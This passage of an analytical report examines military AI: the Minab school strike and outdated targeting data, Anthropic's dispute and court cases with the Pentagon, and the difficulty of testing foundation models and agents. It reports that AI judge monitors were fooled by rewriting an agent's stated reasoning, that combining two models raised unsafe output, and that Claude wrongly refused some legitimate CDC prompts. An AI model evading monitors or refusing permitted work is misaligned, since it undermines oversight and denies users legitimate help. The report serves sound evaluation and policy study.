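Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon when the war began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). If Amodei does not know what role Claude played, Anthropic can hardly find out whether Claude left something important out of a summary.

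Albergotti concluded in March that people were to blame. His sources, who included former military officials, said that analysts had missed public information about the school and changes in satellite images. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. That may be true if somebody had set the software to compare the images, but it is unclear whether anybody did.

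According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. If so, the system played a larger part than Albergotti's account suggests. But Maven could still have been working as Palantir intended if the database listed the building as part of the base. None of the press accounts identifies a bug, a false match or a corrupted record, so faulty software is the explanation with the least evidence.

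The design may still have been poor. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts about old data were in the Pentagon's "target-development platform". It is unclear whether this platform was Maven, or whether the officers who approved the strike saw the alerts on their own screens. A warning that officers can dismiss with a click is much weaker than one that stops them from adding the site to a strike plan.

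Press accounts citing US officials also blame overreliance on AI. This is plausible because Patriot crews trusted their computers too readily in 2003. Toh and Ayoub cite media investigations of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to an armed group. Some analysts checked its suggestions against one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two, and others did not check them at all. There is less evidence about Minab. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but no published account shows whether that person relied on Maven's suggestion, the old database entry or both.

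### Old data in a fast war

Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the strike. The preliminary inquiry pointed to it, CNN's sources described it in detail, and the satellite images are consistent with it. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, so the records were wrong long before anyone was under time pressure.

Time pressure helps explain why nobody corrected the Minab entry. Three people told CNN that Pentagon leaders pressed officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts first updated the targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including Minab's, stayed as they were. Two military databases indicated that the Iranian information needed updating before use, but senior commanders went ahead for what Cohen's sources called "expediency".

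This evidence comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to shift blame from analysts to commanders. But it fits the speed of the campaign, which struck more than 1,000 targets in a day and 13,000 within a month. If only one in 1,000 of those targets had an error like the one in Minab, there would be about 13 such errors.

Basic checks need not have slowed the war much. If an analyst takes 15 minutes to compare an old image of a site with a recent one, checking 1,000 sites takes 250 hours. Eleven analysts could do that in two 12-hour shifts each. Fully verifying a target takes far longer, but a quick comparison might have revealed the fence and the children and led analysts to send the school back for a proper review. Commanders largely chose the pace, and they could have used some of the hours or days that Maven saves planners for checks.

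Mistakes like this also happened before AI. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly relied on outdated imagery, but that an image should be only the start of checking a target. He called Minab a failure of basic targeting standards. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing military practice can "speed up that type of error".

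Fewer people may have been available to challenge those assumptions. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their checks in recent years by using several sources of intelligence and teams that advised on civilians near a target. Toh and Ayoub write that the Trump administration has since cut back efforts to prevent civilian harm across the Pentagon. Neither source shows that a missing adviser would have spotted this school, but identifying civilians near targets was the kind of work such teams did.

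### What buyers know about the software

The fourth possible explanation is that Maven's contracts did not require checks on the age of its data. Public evidence cannot settle this, because published accounts of Maven do not quote the relevant terms. Toh and Ayoub found that public contract databases give few details about what a contract is for or whether the vendor met its specifications.

Their report does show how little the Pentagon may know about software it buys. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit issued guidelines that asked AI vendors to fill in worksheets on topics such as how they measured performance. A review the next year found that vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check the answers and depended on vendors to monitor themselves. The unit removed the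 guidelines from its website in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon bought Maven licences as commercial items, as it did Anduril's underwater drones. Commercial items are exempt from cost certification, but nothing connects that exemption to the strike on the school.

Safety rules for targeting software were loose as well. When Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026, a 2024 presidential memorandum required tests and impact assessments for some high-impact uses of AI. Agencies could waive these requirements if they would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and could renew the waiver every year. An agency rushing to prepare for a war could easily make that case.

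A September 2025 Army memo offers more direct evidence about vendors' work, though on a different product. It described "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other companies had developed. According to Toh and Ayoub, the memo warned of insider threats, outside attacks and data leaks, and traced them to the system's "black box" nature, which kept the Army from controlling what users could see or do. The Army says it "mitigated" the problems immediately.

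The memo shows that well-funded vendors can deliver software with serious security faults, and that a military reviewer can catch them. It is not evidence that Maven had the same faults, or that poor security contributed to the Minab strike. But the lack of control it describes would also be dangerous in a targeting system, because a buyer needs to see what users do to know whether they are dismissing warnings.

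### What a better contract could have done

The military owned the target list, so Palantir could not have kept it up to date under any ordinary software contract. But a contract could have changed how Maven handled old entries. For example, it could have required the system to show the date someone last verified each site, and to keep any site not verified in the past year out of a strike plan until a named officer recorded a reason for including it. Commanders who bypassed the existing warnings might have bypassed this rule too, but they would have had to do so one target at a time and leave a record.

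According to O'Connor, Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm "so they don't get them". The same problem can affect the buyer's acceptance tests. Suppose testers score a targeting system by how often its suggestions match the military's existing target list. The system would earn a point for suggesting the Minab school, which was listed as part of the base, so it could meet every requirement in its contract and still contribute to a strike that kills children.

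A strike can be unlawful even if Palantir delivered everything its contract required. The laws of war require the people who plan and approve a strike to take feasible precautions to verify the target. According to EconoTimes, the UN mission saw grounds to believe that the attack on the school was a war crime.

A more useful test would include the people as well as the software. Testers could hide sites that have become schools or clinics in a long list of real military targets, give reviewers only as much time as they would have in war, and count how many of the hidden sites they approve as targets. To show with 95% confidence that the team catches at least 99% of such sites, the test would need 299 hidden sites, and the team would have to catch them all. The test would be affordable because it requires no live fire. But commanders could still tell a team that had passed to skip its checks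 when a war began, and a contract with Palantir would not prevent that.

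## Anthropic, the Pentagon and contract limits on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for Maven. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and tried to use its contract to rule out both uses. The government responded by trying to exclude the company from federal and defence business.

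### "Any lawful use"

In a memorandum on military AI issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A vendor that accepts this provision can no longer forbid a use that the law allows. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews and tests, so the Pentagon could put the vendor's model into such a weapon.

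According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but they had always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

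In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

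### Reliability and authority

Anthropic's main argument on weapons concerned reliability. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said that the proposed limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise.

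Buyers normally want suppliers to warn them about a product's limits. When a gun maker tells an army the maximum safe barrel pressure, it is not trying to direct military operations. But the court's summary of the emails contains no error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far Claude fell short of the reliability needed. Anthropic also defended its limits as part of its "deeply held values", which made the dispute look less technical. Its objection to surveillance was partly legal, since Amodei thought existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

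The Pentagon's argument was about authority, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The president and his appointees answer to voters and Congress for how the country fights, while a company's executives do not. Thayer (2026), writing for a conservative think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds the practical concern that if the military depends on an AI system and the vendor reserves control over lawful uses, commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do with it.

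Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting supports this concern. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about a minute to decide, so a phone call would be too slow for missile defence. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The two sides could also have written an exception for missile defence into the contract in advance.

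The Pentagon had a good argument about who decides whether a use is lawful, and Anthropic had a good argument about whether Claude is reliable enough for that use. A government decision that a use is lawful does not determine whether Claude can tell a bus from an armoured vehicle. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the restriction would have had little effect on the military at the time, and the two sides were mostly arguing about who could change that policy later.

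### Two designations, two courts

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries.

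In a four-page justification, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Government lawyers later backed away from the claim that the company had secret access to the model. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

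Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought its challenge in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order blocks the wider campaign against the company but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

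| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | The 2010 provision | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won by two judges to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished a critic and given it no chance to respond first | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk |
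| Effect | No government-wide ban or contractor boycott | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems |

The appeals judges were more concerned about the technology than about Anthropic's motives. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that in May Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

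On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

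A final victory for Anthropic might not change much for the military. By September the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). No court has required the Pentagon to move the work back.

It is unclear what terms other AI companies accepted, or whether any of them has an enforceable limit on autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic,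 based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Since the January memorandum covers every AI contract, any enforceable limit another company has would probably have to be a technical safeguard or a promise to follow existing law.

### What a restriction can do for safety

A use restriction is most useful before anyone builds the weapon. If an official wants to put Claude in an attack drone, the restriction means the official must first negotiate with Anthropic, which knows the most about how Claude fails. It also gives cautious officials a reason to refuse. Without the restriction, the programme office might learn of a weakness only when testers or troops find it.

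Anthropic could not enforce its restriction on autonomous weapons. The military version of Claude has a safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If a unit had connected Claude to a weapon on a classified network, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or the news.

The Pentagon's own auditors could read the scores. But if troops sent a million prompts a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the auditors would have 1,000 false alarms to check every day, and a real violation might look much like an ordinary question about targeting. It would be easier to check what the model is connected to. If Claude's output can reach a weapon's firing controls without a person's approval, the unit has broken the rule, whatever the prompts were. An independent inspector with a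 security clearance could check these connections and tell the vendor only whether the military was complying.

Such an inspection would miss a system in which a person approves each attack after a one-second glance. The contract would have to specify how much time and information that person needs.

A vendor could instead train its model to refuse forbidden tasks. This would work without monitoring, but the model might also refuse legitimate tasks. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A wrongful refusal during a missile attack could be much more serious.

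Contract limits on autonomous weapons would leave many dangers in place even if the Pentagon fully complied with them. US forces reportedly used Claude in Iran, in a system where people made the final decision, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the Minab strike. A contract restriction also applies only to one vendor's customers, so the Pentagon can switch to a company with looser terms. A law or directive applies whichever model the Pentagon buys.

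### Why a foundation model is hard to test

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that users adapt to many tasks. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that these models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). The lawyers were defending the exclusion of Anthropic, but their argument also supports the company's position on weapons, because letting a model choose targets requires at least as thorough an evaluation as allowing it on the Pentagon's networks.

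The comparison between sabotage and ordinary error is imperfect, because a saboteur can hide a fault from testers. But the government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with a rival's model doesn't solve the testing problem.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. This is reasonable for a defined task such as summarising reports. But a foundation model can also write code, plan a supply route or propose a target, and a good score on one task is weak evidence that it will do another well. A drone's recognition software, by contrast, has a single job, so testers can show it 1,000 vehicles and count the mistakes.

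Testers also need questions the model has not seen, but vendors train foundation models on so much text that testers can hardly be sure it contains no similar questions.

Agents are harder still. An AI agent is a model that can use tools, remember earlier work and carry out a task in many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is

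0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

In practice, an AI agent's errors are rarely independent, because the agent may notice and correct a mistake or build the rest of its plan on it. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised "rigorous testing" throughout.

### A review of 240 testing practices

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing methods could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They worked out what each method assumes about the system under test, then compared these assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents. They also interviewed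 about a dozen specialists.

They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it | Narrower claim that testers might support |
|---|---|---|
| They can specify the system's behaviour in advance | It invents new actions, chooses its own sources and may gain tools after approval | It is fit for one limited role, its steps are sound as well as its answers, and fixed rules block the most dangerous actions |
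| The system stays stable | Small variations build up over many steps, and its memory changes without a software update | Testers have measured how much it varies, and can detect, trace and correct changes |
| Parts that work alone will work together | Agents send each other free text that nobody specified | Testers have tested the whole team and traced how errors spread |
| A person can supervise it | It acts faster and is harder to understand | None offered, because the review did not assess methods for this |

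Some experimental evidence counts against the third assumption. In a 2024 experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time when they combined the two. A vendor's model could therefore pass every test on its own and still contribute to an unsafe system. The Navy's drone boats, which combined one company's hull with another's software, failed in a similar way.

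The narrower claims depend on methods that are mostly new and untested in military conditions. In one, a second AI model judges the agent's steps. But in another study the review cites, researchers raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% by rewriting the agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions. An enemy who could influence that reasoning might fool the judge too. Richard and colleagues recommend using these judges to look for problems rather than to certify a system.

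They also want evidence to expire. Under current practice, a declared change, such as new software, triggers new tests. But an agent that has accumulated memories for three months may behave differently without any declared change. The army would therefore have to keep monitoring the agent and repeatedly decide whether to keep using it, with a named owner for each remaining uncertainty.

The review carefully analyses what public documents assume, but Richard and colleagues did not test any agents. They inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and chose their interviewees through personal contacts. Secret military programmes may have better methods. The review is therefore good evidence that the published methods cannot justify broad claims about agents, but it does not show how often agents would fail.

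### A system that moves military units

In one of the review's five scenarios, a system tracks which units are available and keeps proposing new tasks for them. One proposal would move a maintenance unit between support areas. The other would reassign the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force attacks, and leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

Testers cannot test every case, so they normally group similar cases and test one example from each group. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester could put them in the same group, test only the harmless one and pass the system. A complete list of units would not help, because the danger depends on the combination of unit, time and plan.

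The narrower claims would lead to a different test. The army might first limit the system to one theatre and a few kinds of unit. Testers would check whether the system had consulted the plan of attack before proposing a move, because a system that ignores the plan may still propose a safe move by luck. They would run the same situation 100 times and count how often the system exposed the main force. Engineers would also add a rule that blocks any order to move a screening unit within, say, 12 hours of an attack unless the commander approves.

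This rule may be the most valuable part because it is ordinary software, so testers can check that it blocks the forbidden orders without understanding the model that proposes them. But the rule will not apply if the database still lists the screening unit under last week's task. Outdated records caused the same kind of problem at Minab. The rule also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of.

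An officer would still have to approve each proposal. If 360 arrive in a 12-hour shift, the officer has an average of two minutes for each, but if half of them arrive in the busiest hour, that falls to 20 seconds during that hour. Richard and colleagues want armies to measure how often officers reject proposals and record why. A low rejection rate could mean that the system is good or that the officer has stopped checking, so testers should also plant bad proposals and see how many the officer catches.

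### How safe is safe enough?

Better tests would not settle how often a weapon may be allowed to fail. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that the rush to adopt military AI is lowering the safety thresholds that governments set for other dangerous technology. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI.

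Khlaaf and West take nuclear power as their model. During the Cold War, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that the risk from a nuclear plant should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, and that designers should aim far lower. He thought engineers should measure risk and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has held a public debate about how much risk to accept from AI. Instead, they say, AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards, cited a race with China to justify them, and borrowed terms such as "safety case" without the strict methods that once went with them.

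This argument counts against both sides of the Anthropic dispute. If engineers should only measure risk, Anthropic should have published Claude's error rates and left the decision to others. But a defense secretary's memorandum is no substitute for public debate, and the phrase "any lawful use" sets no threshold for acceptable risk. Congress would be a better place to set one.

The best reply to Khlaaf and West is that an army cannot choose zero risk. If it rejects an autonomous weapon, soldiers will do the same job with other weapons and make mistakes too. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong vehicle in 10 of every 1,000 strikes, and a drone does so in five. Rejecting the drone because it fails to meet a threshold borrowed from nuclear power would double the number of mistaken attacks. Testers may also be unable to show that a weapon meets such a threshold, since showing an error rate below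 one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without an error.

Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, and if one fires on a bus, another may intervene. Thousands of drones with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, especially if an enemy has learned how to cause it. But the comparison still matters, because drones that make fewer mistakes than soldiers would spare people whom soldiers would have hit by mistake. A sensible threshold would require the drone to do better than soldiers on average and limit how many drones could attack before someone had checked the first results.
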